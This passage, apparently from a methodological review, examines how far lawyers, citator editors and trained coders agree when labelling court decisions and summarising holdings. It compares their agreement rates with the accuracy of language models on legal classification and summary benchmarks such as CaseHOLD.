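In a small independent check, Kirschenfeld's *Yellow Flag Fever* (2016) compared two citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, on 116 cases to which KeyCite had given a yellow flag, its milder warning. The two treated the same later decision as most negative in only 31 cases. Kirschenfeld did not consider this strong evidence about their reliability, partly because Shepard's doesn't identify a most negative decision and he had to infer one from the order of its list.

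The labels on those 31 shared decisions are more useful. Shepard's and KeyCite gave identical labels to 12 of them, always "distinguished by", and labels that differed by a single word to two more. Kirschenfeld read the opinions behind the remaining 17 and found both labels accurate in five cases, only one accurate in ten and neither accurate in two. Shepard's was right in 11 of the 17 and KeyCite in nine.

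In one of the five cases where both were right, Shepard's used "criticized by" and KeyCite used "rejected by". The later court had refused to apply the earlier court's test for whose state of mind counted when the government applied for a wiretap, and either phrase describes that. Another court listed *Brandenburger v. Thompson* among several decisions that relied on a theory the Supreme Court had since disapproved. Shepard's used "questioned by", which its published definitions reserve for cases whose authority later events have put in doubt. KeyCite used "disagreed with by", although the later court had expressed no disagreement of its own.

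Both labels were accurate in about 29% of these 17 cases. With such a small sample, the match with the upper limit from Hellyer's data is a coincidence, but both studies suggest that only a minority of the differences were between two acceptable labels. KeyCite did not define its phrases, so Kirschenfeld wrote his own definitions with the help of two dictionaries. Some of KeyCite's apparent mistakes may therefore reflect only a different understanding of a phrase by its editors.

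A more serious weakness is that each study depends on a single reader. Hellyer alone decided which citations were ambiguous, so he was in effect predicting whether other experts would disagree with him. People who have settled on an answer may underestimate how reasonable the alternatives are. Without a second reader, there is no agreement rate for the labels used to grade everyone else.

It isn't obvious which way Hellyer's judgments might be biased. He recorded which of the citators' labels were acceptable, so he probably saw those labels as he read, which could have made him more lenient than a reader who had to write a label from scratch. Another reader would have found more errors by being stricter, or fewer by seeing more room for interpretation. The 8% is better understood as one careful librarian's estimate than as a measurement of how often legal experts would disagree.

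### Language models and Hellyer's labels

Demir and Canbaz gave the 239 citations to four language models from 2025 and asked each to name the treatment. They used 16 fine labels, close to the citators' own phrases, and sorted these into five broad groups. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any label Hellyer had accepted. Where he had explicitly corrected a citator's label, only his correction counted.

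Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the broad groups, at 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the fine labels, at 67.7%. These scores are less impressive because the labels were so unevenly distributed. A program that always answered "distinguished by" would have scored about 55% on the fine labels, and one that always chose the broad group containing that label would have scored about 65% on the broad groups.

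GPT-5-mini did worst on some of the labels that the publishers also found hard. It identified only four of the 36 citations that Hellyer had labelled "criticized by" and none of the nine labelled "questioned by". In Kirschenfeld's study, Shepard's used one of those two phrases in 15 of the 17 cases where its label differed from KeyCite's. The model may have missed "questioned by" partly because the label is rare, but "criticized by" was the second most common label in the benchmark. It seems difficult for both editors and models to distinguish between criticising, questioning and declining to follow a case.

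At least one of the models' supposed mistakes was a reasonable answer. In *In re Hatfield*, a bankruptcy court said that the rule in an earlier case, *In re Matthews*, led to "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to follow it. The benchmark's answer was "not followed", but a model chose the group for criticism. Demir and Canbaz accept that both answers are defensible. Hellyer had not marked this citation as ambiguous, and the benchmark counted the model's answer as wrong. So his 8% probably leaves out some legitimate disagreement.

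Another mistake was clearly the model's. A court had corrected a claimant who read *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly, and the model mislabeled this as narrowing *Kail* itself, when the court had treated *Kail* neutrally. A senior editor could settle that label by rereading the passage, but rereading wouldn't help much with *Matthews*.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so Demir and Canbaz also scored the answers by severity. They ranked the five groups from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated precedent, and measured how far each answer was from Hellyer's. On the broad groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average, and more than half of its answers were exactly right. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models read the full opinion or only the paragraphs about the earlier case, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading the key passage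 or failing to find it.

### Matched headnotes in West and Lexis

Publishers classify the same cases in their subject indexes as well as in their citators. Mart (2010), in *The Relevance of Results Generated by Human Indexing and Computer Algorithms*, found ten pairs of matching headnotes, one from West and one from Lexis, in important federal and California cases. For each pair, she followed the links that the two companies' subject indexes and citators attached to the headnotes, and judged whether the cases they led to were relevant. Since both headnotes made the same point about the same decision, any difference in the results came from the publishers' indexes and citators. The results differed enough for Mart to recommend that researchers adjust their strategies to the system they use.

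Ten pairs are enough to show that such differences exist and to examine them closely, but too few to estimate how common they are. If five of ten randomly chosen pairs had some feature, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 19% to 81%. Mart's pairs also came from important cases, which later courts cite often and on many different points, so the two publishers had much more to disagree about than they would in an ordinary case with three citations.

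Her follow-up covered ninety cases. Filevine reports that only 33% of the citator results appeared in both KeyCite and Shepard's. Each service returned relevant results that the other missed, and these made up 42% of Shepard's results and 31% of KeyCite's. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the differences in the first study were due to chance.

We can learn little from these figures about disagreement between experts, however. In Mart's account, algorithms at both companies chose which citing cases to link to a headnote, so the 33% compares one program with another. The subject indexes allow people to be compared with software, because West's editors had classified its headnotes while Lexis had mainly used algorithms. Mart found that the human classification still had an advantage in relevance. This is modest evidence that editors' labels are valid as well as consistent, at least compared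 with the software available in 2013.

Software may also have affected the citator labels that Hellyer and Kirschenfeld studied. Kirschenfeld notes that Mart assumed human editors applied Shepard's phrases while an algorithm probably applied KeyCite's, but he found only a general impression to support this. Demir and Canbaz describe all three citators as the work of teams of legal editors. If Mart was right about KeyCite, some of its conflicts with Shepard's were between a program and a lawyer, and counting them would overstate how often two lawyers disagree.

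## How consistently trained coders classify court opinions

Citator editors at rival companies follow different rules, so some of their disagreement comes from company policy. Academics who study courts avoid this problem by writing a single codebook, which lists the questions to ask about each opinion and the permitted answers, and training all their research assistants to apply it. These assistants, called coders, are often law students rather than practising lawyers.

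Two American databases became the models for this work. The political scientist Harold Spaeth created the Supreme Court Database, which covers every case the Court formally decides. In 1988 Donald Songer began a similar database for the federal appeals courts, following Spaeth's protocol (Hurwitz and Kuersten, *Changes in the Circuits*, 2012). The appeals courts publish too many opinions for coders to read them all, so Songer drew a random sample. With later additions, it contains about 23,000 opinions from 1925 to 2002, or about 5% of the 440,000 that the courts published between 1892 and 2025.

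### Easy and hard questions

More than one person coded 250 of the appeals cases, and Songer's codebook reports how often they agreed. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2024), in *Lawma*, compared some of these rates with the accuracy of Lawma 8B, a language model they had trained on the database:

| What the coders recorded | Coder agreement | Disputed cases out of 250 | Lawma 8B accuracy |
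|---|---|---|---|
| Which appeals court decided the case | 100% | 0 | 93.2% |
| General issue | 97.6% | 6 | 93.2% |
| Treatment of the decision under review | 95.2% | 12 | 91.1% |
| Ideological direction, first issue | 94% | 15 | 80.5% |
| Ideological direction, second issue | 85.6% | 36 | 67.5% |
| Origin of the case | 83.2% | 42 | 80.1% |
| Procedure | 78% | 55 | 75.2% |
| Weight of the evidence | 76% | 60 | 78.7% |

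The coders never disagreed about which court had decided a case, since a published opinion names it. The general issue was nearly as easy, because there were only eight broad areas, such as criminal, economic and labor cases. Questions about the court's reasoning were harder. A court can discuss the evidence at length without clearly ruling on its weight, so coders have to decide whether it ruled on that at all. Coders also disagreed about where the case had originated in 42 cases, perhaps because some disputes pass through several courts or agencies before an appeal.

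Coders agreed on ideological direction 94% of the time for the first issue, even though it sounds like the most subjective item on the list. The codebook defines direction by rule. In a federal tax case, for example, a win for the taxpayer counts as conservative, whoever the taxpayer is. Coders therefore need to decide only what the case was about and who won. For the second issue, they must also decide whether the case has one. About 15% of cases in the database do, which would be 37 or 38 out of 250. If the published rate covers all 250 cases, the 36 disputes are almost as many as the expected second issues.

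High agreement can also mean that one answer was almost always right. The coders agreed perfectly on a variable called COMMENT, but the sampling figures in *Lawma* imply that about 99.9% of cases have the same code. Coders could have agreed almost as often by entering that code every time without reading the opinions.

Agreement on the weight of the evidence looks worse after the same check. One answer applied to about 78% of cases, so coders choosing answers at random, but with the same overall frequencies, would have agreed 60% to 65% of the time. That puts kappa between 0.31 and 0.39, well below the usual threshold of about 0.67. For the general issue, the same calculation gives a kappa of at least 0.95. These are rough estimates, because the 250 cases may have had a different mix of answers from the one assumed here. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*,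 point out that Songer's documentation does not explain how he selected those cases.

Coders still make some plain mistakes on easy questions. Lone Dissent's blog post *SCDB* (2019) lists wrong docket numbers and dates in the Supreme Court Database. The database's compilers took early decision dates from a document prepared by the Court's library, but the date for *United States v. McDowell* doesn't match that document. This is label error in the strict sense, because anyone who compared the database with the document would withdraw the label.

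### How models compare with coders

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the two databases into 260 classification tasks and trained Lawma models of several sizes on the existing codes. The largest answered 88% of the test questions correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model they tried, scored 78% without that training. They left many cases with the most common answer out of the test so that a model couldn't score well by repeating that answer. The accuracy figures in the table above are corrected for this so that they can be compared with the coders' agreement rates.

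On average, Lawma 8B was 7.6 percentage points below coder agreement on the appeals court tasks. Agreement is not an upper bound on performance, for the reasons given earlier, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat it as a natural one. Disagreement between coders is also a poor explanation for the model's mistakes. The model named the wrong court in 7% of cases, although the coders agreed on the court in every case. It may have lacked the information, because it read only the majority opinion, which may not name the court. Its accuracy on direction was 13.5 points below coder agreement for the first issue and 18.1 points below for the second.

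The model scored higher than the coders' agreement rate only when classifying the weight of the evidence, by 2.7 points. This lead is less impressive than it looks because always giving the most common answer would have scored about 78%, within a point of the model.

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec later coded all 440,000 appeals court opinions with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025 that they did not train on the codes. It matched Songer's coders on 90.2% of general issues, 87.0% of dispositions and 81.9% of ideological directions. These results are close to Lawma 8B's, although the scoring was slightly more lenient because it counted a match with either of a case's two issues.

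The prompts asked the model for the issue, the interest at stake, which side represented it and who won. The researchers then used a table to work out the decision's ideological direction. The prompts avoided the words "liberal" and "conservative" because in early tests the model sometimes followed its own associations instead of the codebook. For example, if an environmental group challenges a government regulation, many people would call a win for the group liberal, but they might also call a decision upholding the regulation liberal.

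Splitting the question up also showed that the model sometimes reached the right direction for the wrong reasons. It got the direction right in 81.9% of cases, but answered all four underlying questions correctly in only 67.8%. In labor cases, the figures were 67.4% and 38.3%. Human coders could also agree on a direction after reading a case differently, and an agreement rate for the final label would not show this.

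### When reliable codes mislead

Coders who agree can still share a mistake or an unsuitable definition. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec checked Songer's codes against separate administrative records of federal appeals. The coders had agreed on the treatment of the decision under review in 95.2% of cases, which would imply an error rate of about 2.5% per coder if their errors were independent. But the published codes matched the records in only 88.3% of cases. For the general issue, coders agreed 97.6% of the time, while their codes matched the records in 85.6% of civil cases.

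Coder error explains only part of this gap. The records use different categories, which Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec had to translate into Songer's, and they also contain errors. They list about 14,000 cases with a dissent but omit roughly 13,000 others that the two researchers found. Some mismatches come from different definitions. Songer's coders classified the first-named responding party, whereas the records flag a case if any responding party lacks a lawyer. In the flagged cases, the coders had recorded an individual as the responding party only a third of the time.

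Definitions are also the main problem Shapiro (2009), in *Coding Complexity*, found in Spaeth's database. Many scholars used its codes for issues and legal provisions to study how law affects the Court's decisions. Shapiro argued that the codes do not reliably show what role law and doctrine played in a case, and identified several studies whose use of the database made their results unreliable. To test this, Shapiro recoded a random sample of recent cases and found that the database left out significant information about law and doctrine, especially law about the courts themselves and the structure of government.

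The Supreme Court Database codebook describes the criteria for identifying an issue as "hard to articulate" and instructs coders to classify a case by its public policy subject, such as sex discrimination, rather than its legal basis, such as the equal protection clause. Coders normally assign only one issue to each legal provision. If a case like *Dunn* reached the Court, two coders could easily agree to file it under economic activity, the area that includes claims for injury. A researcher studying when landlords must act on a warning would learn nothing from that code, even if coders applied it reliably.

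Old cases cause a similar problem. Spaeth designed the issue list for the twentieth century, and the compilers later applied it to decisions going back to 1791. The list puts debtors' rights under civil rights, so that area now contains many nineteenth-century cases that have little to do with civil rights as people understand them today. A historian who counted these as civil rights cases would be making a mistake, even if the coders followed their instructions correctly.

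A separate code for legal provisions should supply some of the missing law, but Shapiro found it unreliable too. Shapiro's evidence, like Hellyer's on citators, comes from one scholar's recoding. It is somewhat stronger where the database omits a provision, because another reader can check whether the opinion relies on that provision.

Harvey and Woodruff (2013), in *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database*, looked for a bias that coders might share. The direction code in Spaeth's database, as in Songer's, depends on the issue code. The political science blog Good Authority illustrates this with *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States*, a 1969 case about a joint operating agreement between two newspapers. A ruling for the newspapers would count as liberal in a First Amendment case but conservative in an antitrust case. A coder who expects liberal rulings from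 a liberal Court might therefore code the issue as the First Amendment without noticing the bias.

In a sample of broadly comparable cases, Harvey and Woodruff found that the issue code depended on who had won and on the Court's known preferences, in the direction that confirmation bias predicts. They also found that the direction codes, compared with more objective measures of the Court's judgments, exaggerated the effect of the justices' preferences on outcomes and understated the effect of Congress's preferences. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued that this may have led researchers to reject the idea that Congress constrains the Court, despite strong evidence for it.

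The Court's wording, rather than the coders' expectations, could explain the pattern, because the codebook requires coders to identify the issue from the Court's own statements about the case. If liberal justices tend to justify a ruling for newspapers by appealing to free speech, a coder with no expectations would choose the First Amendment more often when liberals are in the majority. Comparing similar cases reduces this problem but may not remove it, because justices can describe similar disputes differently. A better test would be to hide the justices' names and the result from some coders and see whether their issue codes differed from the other coders'. Ordinary agreement rates can't reveal the bias, since coders who know who sat on the Court are likely to share expectations.

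### Labelling passages

Coders of passages face an extra difficulty because a sentence or paragraph may do several things at once. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues (2023) asked four upper-year law students to label paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions that interpret statutes. Formal reasoning applies a rule more or less mechanically, while grand reasoning also considers what makes sense socially, politically and economically. A third label, "none", covered everything else. The Court once had to decide, for example, whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for import duties. Formal reasoning might rely on a dictionary, while grand reasoning might consider the purpose of the duty.

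The students worked on the codebook together for a semester, discussing paragraphs they disagreed on and measuring their agreement every week. Before the fifth week they received a decision chart, which had them answer a series of guided questions instead of choosing a label directly. Agreement rose afterwards. The chart probably helped, but the students were also gaining practice and revising the definitions, and no comparison group worked without a chart. Their final Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.63. Thalken and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the ambiguity of some passages, especially when annotators read them without the rest of the case.

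The students could also mark a label as low confidence, and did so for 11.2% of formal paragraphs, 6.0% of grand ones and 1.7% of those labelled none. Overall, they marked only 101 of 2,748 paragraphs this way, or less than 4%. But an alpha of 0.63 means that any two students disagreed on about 18% of the paragraphs used to measure agreement, if those had a similar mix of labels. The students were therefore often confident about labels that another student would have disagreed with. This is another reason to doubt Hellyer's estimate that only 8% of citator treatments were ambiguous.

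Models trained on these labels also did worst on formal reasoning. The best one, LEGAL-BERT, had an F1 score of 0.88 for paragraphs labelled none, 0.68 for grand reasoning and 0.55 for formal reasoning. The students' uncertainty may have contributed, but formal paragraphs were also the rarest, so the model had fewer examples to learn from. GPT-4, given the codebook's definitions but no training on the labels, averaged only 0.22, which is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

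Bhattacharya, Paul and colleagues obtained much higher agreement in *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments*. Three senior law students sorted 9,380 sentences from 50 judgments of India's Supreme Court into seven roles: facts, arguments, precedents, statutes, the lower court's ruling, the present court's ruling and the court's reasons for its decision (the ratio). Even the two students who agreed least gave the same label to 96.9% of sentences, and their kappa works out at 0.96.

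The two students differed on 289 sentences, and in 172 of these one student chose the ratio and the other did not. The other student often labelled the sentence as a precedent (47), a fact (40), the lower court's ruling (25) or the present court's ruling (21). These roles are hard to separate from the ratio because a court gives its reasons by discussing facts and earlier decisions. In 145 of the 172 sentences, the same student chose the ratio. Random slips would have been more evenly split, so the two students probably had different standards for what counts as a reason.

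In this scheme, the ratio includes the court's application of the law and its supporting reasons, and it accounts for almost 39% of all sentences. The students didn't have to pick out the proposition necessary for the judgment or decide how broadly to state it, so their high agreement on the ratio doesn't mean that lawyers can easily find a holding. For *Dunn*, they could have labelled several paragraphs about the letter and the loose step as ratio without choosing between the narrow and broad statements of the rule.

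Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that their best model confused the same pairs of labels as the students, but their counts only partly support this. The model confused facts and arguments 374 times, more than a quarter of its mistakes, while the two students did so only 22 times. Most of the model's 374 mistakes must have had some other cause, such as the small number of argument sentences in the training data.

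Some apparent disagreement came from how students highlighted the text, not from how they interpreted the law. Average agreement on arguments was 0.69 when a label counted as a match only if both students had highlighted exactly the same text, and 0.95 when partly overlapping highlights also counted. Much of the difference came from students who left out the full stop at the end of a sentence.

### What training and guidelines changed

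Training can also filter annotators. For *HKJudge*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten graduate students in legal linguistics to label about 290,000 sentences from Hong Kong criminal judgments with 26 roles. They trained the students in several rounds and accepted no work until everyone scored above 80% against an answer key. On the 10% of sentences that more than one person labelled, kappa was 0.8, which is high for so many categories. But annotators who train for a test like this learn the standard of whoever wrote the key. If the key contained a mistaken rule, the training would have spread the mistake while raising agreement.

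Even after training, most of the errors and ambiguity concerned whether a sentence recorded an admission or merely an assertion. When a judgment reports that a lawyer "accepted" something about a client's conduct, the sentence may be a formal admission on the client's behalf or a neutral description of the lawyer's position. The answer depends partly on whether the lawyer had authority to bind the client, which may not be clear from the sentence. Annotators took borderline cases to senior experts, but without that information the experts could only have chosen a convention for labeling them.

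*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* tested how much improving the annotation guidelines could help. The guidelines were piloted on more than 200 decisions before four law students, led by a doctoral student, annotated 272 decisions of two Czech supreme courts. The project took over 1,000 hours. The annotators marked which of eight types of argument appeared in each paragraph, then judged whether the decision as a whole was formalistic.

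Agreement depended heavily on the type of argument. In the two parts of the project, alpha was 0.95 and 0.94 for arguments from case law, and 0.94 and 0.90 for arguments from legal scholarship, both of which usually come with a visible citation. For arguments from practical consequences, alpha was only 0.20 and 0.21. For arguments from the wording of a statute, alpha fell from 0.54 to 0.28, so extra practice did not help, although this type was rare enough that a few paragraphs could affect the figure.

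For the three least reliable types, the team tried clearer definitions, more examples, merged categories and flowcharts, with only modest gains. It reported that clear mistakes were rare and that annotators usually had good reasons for either label. It attributed the disagreement to the legal concepts, which are clear in textbook examples but not in most real decisions. This is more direct evidence of legitimate disagreement than an agreement rate, because the team examined the disputes. But the team also wrote the guidelines, so it had some reason to blame the concepts rather than its own instructions.

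When annotators judged whether a whole decision was formalistic, kappa was 0.65. Given how common each answer was, that implies agreement on about 83% of decisions. Annotators could agree fairly often on the overall label while disagreeing about some of the arguments behind it. They did not choose the label by counting arguments. In the pilot work, some decisions full of formalistic arguments were not formalistic overall, for instance because a single appeal to principle had decided the case.

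A senior arbiter settled each remaining dispute about an argument by choosing one of the annotators' proposed labels. As a result, each label in the final dataset had the approval of at least two people. The team also published the original labels, so other researchers can see where the annotators disagreed.

In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, two law students with a background in tax and corporate law annotated 42 opinions on corporate reorganisations after six hours of training and three practice cases. They labelled passages, linked each reason to the conclusion it supported, and added steps the court had left unstated. On the ten cases that both annotated independently, the labels were more reliable than the links. When the two students' passages had to match one to one, agreement on the presence of a direct link was at most 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They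 agreed more often on whether one passage supported another, either directly or through other passages.

The students' annotations were least reliable for unstated steps. The guidelines told them to add a step only when strictly necessary, but one added 11 and the other 30. They seem to have understood "necessary" differently. In one comparison of 64 places where either might have added a step, they made the same choice in 43, but in 41 of those neither had added anything.

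A law professor then chose one student's complete annotation for each of the ten cases, without combining the two versions. This kept each analysis coherent, but the gold labels for a case also reflected the chosen student's threshold for adding steps, even where the professor might have preferred the other student's choice.

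## How far lawyers agree on summaries of holdings

A program can check whether two coders chose the same label from a list, but two lawyers who summarise *Dunn* will almost never write the same sentence, even if they agree completely about the case. One may state the holding more broadly than the other, or mention that the court rejected a duty of weekly inspection when the other leaves it out. They may also state the same rule in different words.

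Counting shared words doesn't solve this, because two statements of the same rule may share few words, and changing one word can change the rule. *JUDGEBERT* points out that in Quebec a bicycle is legally a vehicle but not an automobile, so a summary of an insurance contract that swaps "vehicle" and "automobile" can misstate what the contract covers. Researchers therefore usually show lawyers a finished summary, ask them to judge it, and measure how often their judgments agree.

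How much lawyers agree depends a good deal on the question. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether a cited authority supported a given proposition. All three checked the same ten citations from one dataset and were unanimous on nine. Ten is a small sample, and the bad citations that the researchers had deliberately created turned out to be clearly wrong. Open-ended ratings are harder to agree on. When experts scored translations of Swiss legal texts for *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), their agreement, measured by average Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes. Translators don't have to decide how broadly to state a holding, but the experts still agreed less on headnotes, perhaps because headnotes are longer and leave more room to weigh details differently.

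Many studies can't report how far lawyers agree. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found that legal experts evaluated the summaries in only 9% of the studies it covered. For *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a system for Indian consumer law, experts judged 150 summaries from each model, but in a single round, so there was no way to calculate how often they agreed.

### A rubric for EU court decisions

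In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) tried to make such judgments more consistent by using a rubric that divides quality into separate questions. The rubric is used to score legal propositions, which are general statements of law drawn from a court decision, much like headnotes. The researchers interviewed two European law professors about what makes a good proposition, had experts try a draft of the rubric on examples, and then revised it.

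An annotator first checks that the proposition has a stance, an object and a specification. A proposition that lacks any of these is invalid, and the object must be a legal norm, not a fact. The annotator then scores the proposition from 1 to 3 on each of five qualities: fidelity to the decision, conciseness, generality, independence from the facts of the case, and independence from the legal source. Finally, the annotator gives an overall score on the same scale.

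This rubric favors broad statements of a holding, but lawyers disagree about how broadly a holding should be stated. The broad statement of *Dunn* would score better on generality and independence from the facts than the narrow one, although many American lawyers would consider the narrow one closer to the binding holding. Two annotators can therefore give *Dunn* summaries the same scores even if they disagree about what the case decided.

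The test data came from ten decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Two language models each wrote one proposition for each of 50 paragraphs, and a final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law scored all 100 propositions. One proposition stated that an article of an EU framework decision gives a member state a general duty to recognise and carry out a judgment forwarded to it. It received full marks on every criterion except independence from the source, presumably because it named the article.

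The two annotators' agreement was very high, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.96 (0.94 in another part of the paper). Xu and colleagues give this single figure for the rubric as a whole, not one for each quality. However, they report the average and spread of each score, which is enough to estimate how often the annotators gave full marks and how often they would have matched by chance:

| | Average score | Full marks | Matches by chance | Average, established cases | Average, recent cases |
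|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from facts | 2.96 | 96% | 92% | 2.98 | 2.95 |
| Fidelity | 2.95 | 95% | 91% | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Generality | 2.65 | 74% | 59% | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conciseness | 2.48 | 55% | 45% | 2.58 | 2.38 |
| Independence from source | 2.31 | 40% | 43% | 2.52 | 2.11 |
| Overall | 2.50 | 56% | 46% | 2.66 | 2.35 |

The annotators gave nearly every proposition full marks for fidelity, so their agreement on it is weak evidence that they share a standard. Agreement on conciseness or independence from the source would be more informative. The annotators probably agreed often on those too, because frequent disagreement would have made the overall figure much lower than 0.94.

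The object was a significant source of disagreement and the only part that annotators ever found missing. Legal experts who reviewed the results thought the different kinds of legal norm might have confused the annotators. Only five propositions failed, so this disagreement could hardly affect the overall agreement figure. As with the rare "overruled" labels, agreement could be high even if the two annotators never agreed that a proposition was invalid.

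Half the decisions were well-established ones picked by experts, and half were recent. Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether models do better on well-established decisions, which they may have memorised in training. Overall scores were higher for these decisions, but fidelity was almost the same. The models' propositions about them were shorter and cited fewer sources, but were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that differences in how the decisions are structured may explain this.

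The gap is also less certain than it looks. The published test statistics match a calculation that treats all 200 ratings as independent, but each proposition was rated twice, and the two ratings nearly always agree. Counting each proposition once would cut the statistics by about 30%. The overall difference would still be significant, but the difference in conciseness would not. Even with that correction, the comparison would rest on only five decisions per group.

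Xu and colleagues also asked three language models to apply the rubric. Two gave every proposition full marks. The third, GPT-OSS, had an AC1 of 0.91 with one expert and 0.93 with the other, almost as high as the experts' agreement with each other. When it skipped the earlier steps and gave only an overall score, agreement fell to 0.85. The rubric probably helped, but some of the drop may be because overall scores are harder to match than fidelity scores.

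The experts scored established cases significantly higher than recent ones, but GPT-OSS did not. It missed this main pattern in their judgments even though it matched them on most individual scores. It had also written half of the propositions it was judging.

### Five reviewers of German summaries

Germany's Federal Court of Justice often publishes its judgments with guiding principles, which are short statements of the main points. Judges have no binding rules for writing them. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) compared these principles with 200 summaries of 100 judgments. A language model wrote half of them, and a simpler program made the other half by copying two sentences from each judgment.

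Five of the paper's authors reviewed the summaries. Two were fully qualified lawyers, and the others had passed all or part of the first state law examination. Three reviewers answered seven yes-or-no questions about each summary, which gave 600 answers per question. The agreement rates below are estimates from the other two columns:

| Question | Yes answers out of 600 | Average kappa | Agreement rate |
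|---|---|---|---|
| Is it intelligible? | 591 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Are the German and the legal terms correct? | 529 | 0.16 | 82% |
| Does it contain only necessary information? | 56 | 0.11 | 85% |
| Does it cover every point in the official text? | 118 | 0.39 | 81% |
| Does it cover at least three quarters of them? | 273 | 0.43 | 72% |
| Is the legal reasoning free of errors? | 442 | 0.28 | 72% |
| Is it better than the official text? | 1 | 0.80 | over 99% |

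When Steffes and colleagues pooled all seven questions, Fleiss' kappa for each pair of reviewers was between 0.65 and 0.77. They concluded that different legal experts can apply the questions fairly uniformly. They suggested that kappa was lower for individual questions because each had less data, but having less data makes kappa less certain without lowering it on average.

A better explanation is that reviewers can score well on the pooled figure just by knowing which questions usually get a yes. Nearly every summary was intelligible, and almost none was better than the official text. Someone who read no summaries and always gave the most common answer to each question would have matched about 84% of the reviewers' answers, with a pooled kappa of about 0.67, which is within the reviewers' own range.

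The 0.80 for the last question is also misleading. Only one reviewer judged a summary better than the official text, and the other two who read that summary disagreed. We would get the published figure by averaging over all ten pairs of reviewers and counting the eight pairs with no disagreement as perfect agreement.

Reviewers disagreed about language partly because the instructions didn't make clear whether repetition counted as a mistake. The researchers had deliberately let the model repeat itself in some summaries. Some reviewers marked this as a language mistake, while others accepted it because each repeated phrase was grammatical. A clearer rule could settle that disagreement, but it would help less with the eight summaries of copied sentences where reviewers also disagreed about the language. Those sentences were in the court's own words, so reviewers may have disagreed about how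 to use established legal terms.

When reviewers disagreed about legal reasoning, they blamed imprecise wording more than anything else. A vague summary can be right on one reading and wrong on another. Copied sentences also led to disagreement, apparently because each was correct alone but misleading next to the other. For example, a program summarising *Dunn* might copy the sentence upholding the award and then the one about the landlord's supposed duty to inspect the stairs every week, but leave out that the court rejected this duty. One reviewer might object that this makes the missed inspections look like the reason the courier won, while another might accept it because the second sentence only reports an argument. Many judgments were also highly specialised, so reviewers who didn't know the field may have missed errors.

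Agreement was lowest on whether a summary contained only necessary information. Reviewers judged this by comparing the summary with the official version, but an extra point could still be useful, and they had no rule for deciding when it was. The court's judges have the same freedom over what to include when they write the official version.

These disagreements limit what the study can show about models. In a second round, the same reviewers compared two versions of a language model on 60 judgments. One version had trained on judgments with tags marking legal references such as statutes and earlier decisions. By majority vote, its summaries covered at least three quarters of the official points in 42% of cases, against 32% for the version without tags. Steffes and colleagues call this notably better, but the difference is about six summaries, and two reviewers had disagreed on this question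 more than a quarter of the time.

### Whether simpler wording keeps the legal meaning

Agreement was very low in *JUDGEBERT* (26%, with an alpha of 0.10), where five law students read 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms alongside simplified versions by GPT-4 Turbo and scored how well each version kept the legal meaning. They first rated a version as accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1), then started from the top of that range and took off a point for every error, such as an invented detail or an omitted exception.

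Exact matches are less likely on a ten-point scale than on a yes-or-no question, which explains part of the low agreement. The scoring method can also magnify a small difference of opinion. Two students who found the same two omissions would give 8 and 4 if one started in the accurate range and the other in the imprecise range.

Three of the students gave similar scores and often awarded a 10, while the other two were stricter and gave a 1 more often. Greater expertise may have reduced agreement, since *JUDGEBERT* suggests that the stricter pair may have used their legal knowledge to fill in context and case law missing from the isolated passages.

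Nobody tested that explanation, and the pair may just have applied the scale more strictly. One of them also differed from everyone else in finding the simplified text easier to read and in putting most passages in the same general legal category. Neither difference is obviously connected to knowing more law.

The dataset uses the average of the five scores as its final label. If three students gave a version 10 and two gave it 1, the average would be 6.4, although no student thought the version was middling. Despite the students' disagreement, the model trained on these averages predicted them fairly well on passages it had not seen, with a correlation of 0.74. The passages were single clauses from insurance contracts, not holdings, and lawyers might agree more if they could read the whole document.

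### Taking one existing text as the answer

Many datasets avoid these disputes by treating an existing text as the correct answer. The best-known example for holdings is CaseHOLD, which was built from more than 53,000 citations in American court decisions (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021, *When Does Pretraining Help?*). Judges often follow a citation with a short statement in brackets that begins with "holding". CaseHOLD removes that statement, and the task is to choose it from five options. The correct answer is the one the judge wrote, and the other four are similarly worded statements from other citations.

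But a judge writes such a statement to support a particular argument. When a guest slips on ice, as in the earlier example, a court that finds for the guest might cite the broad statement of *Dunn*, and a court that finds for the landlord might cite the narrow one. CaseHOLD would count each statement as correct in its own passage. Zheng and colleagues accept this, describing part of the task as restating a holding to back up an argument. A high score therefore shows skill at fitting a statement to a passage more than at working out what a case decided.

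An experiment in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) supports that reading. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had an F1 score of 0.744 on CaseHOLD. Arvin then replaced the case names and citations with invented ones, so that the model could no longer use them to recall the answer from a real case. The score fell only to 0.728, and 88% of the answers stayed the same.

Most CaseHOLD questions probably have one clear answer. A law student who tried the task got 94% right, and the wrong options usually concern unrelated cases. Zheng and colleagues also excluded options whose wording was too close to the right answer. But that filter compares words, so it can miss an option that makes the same point in different words.

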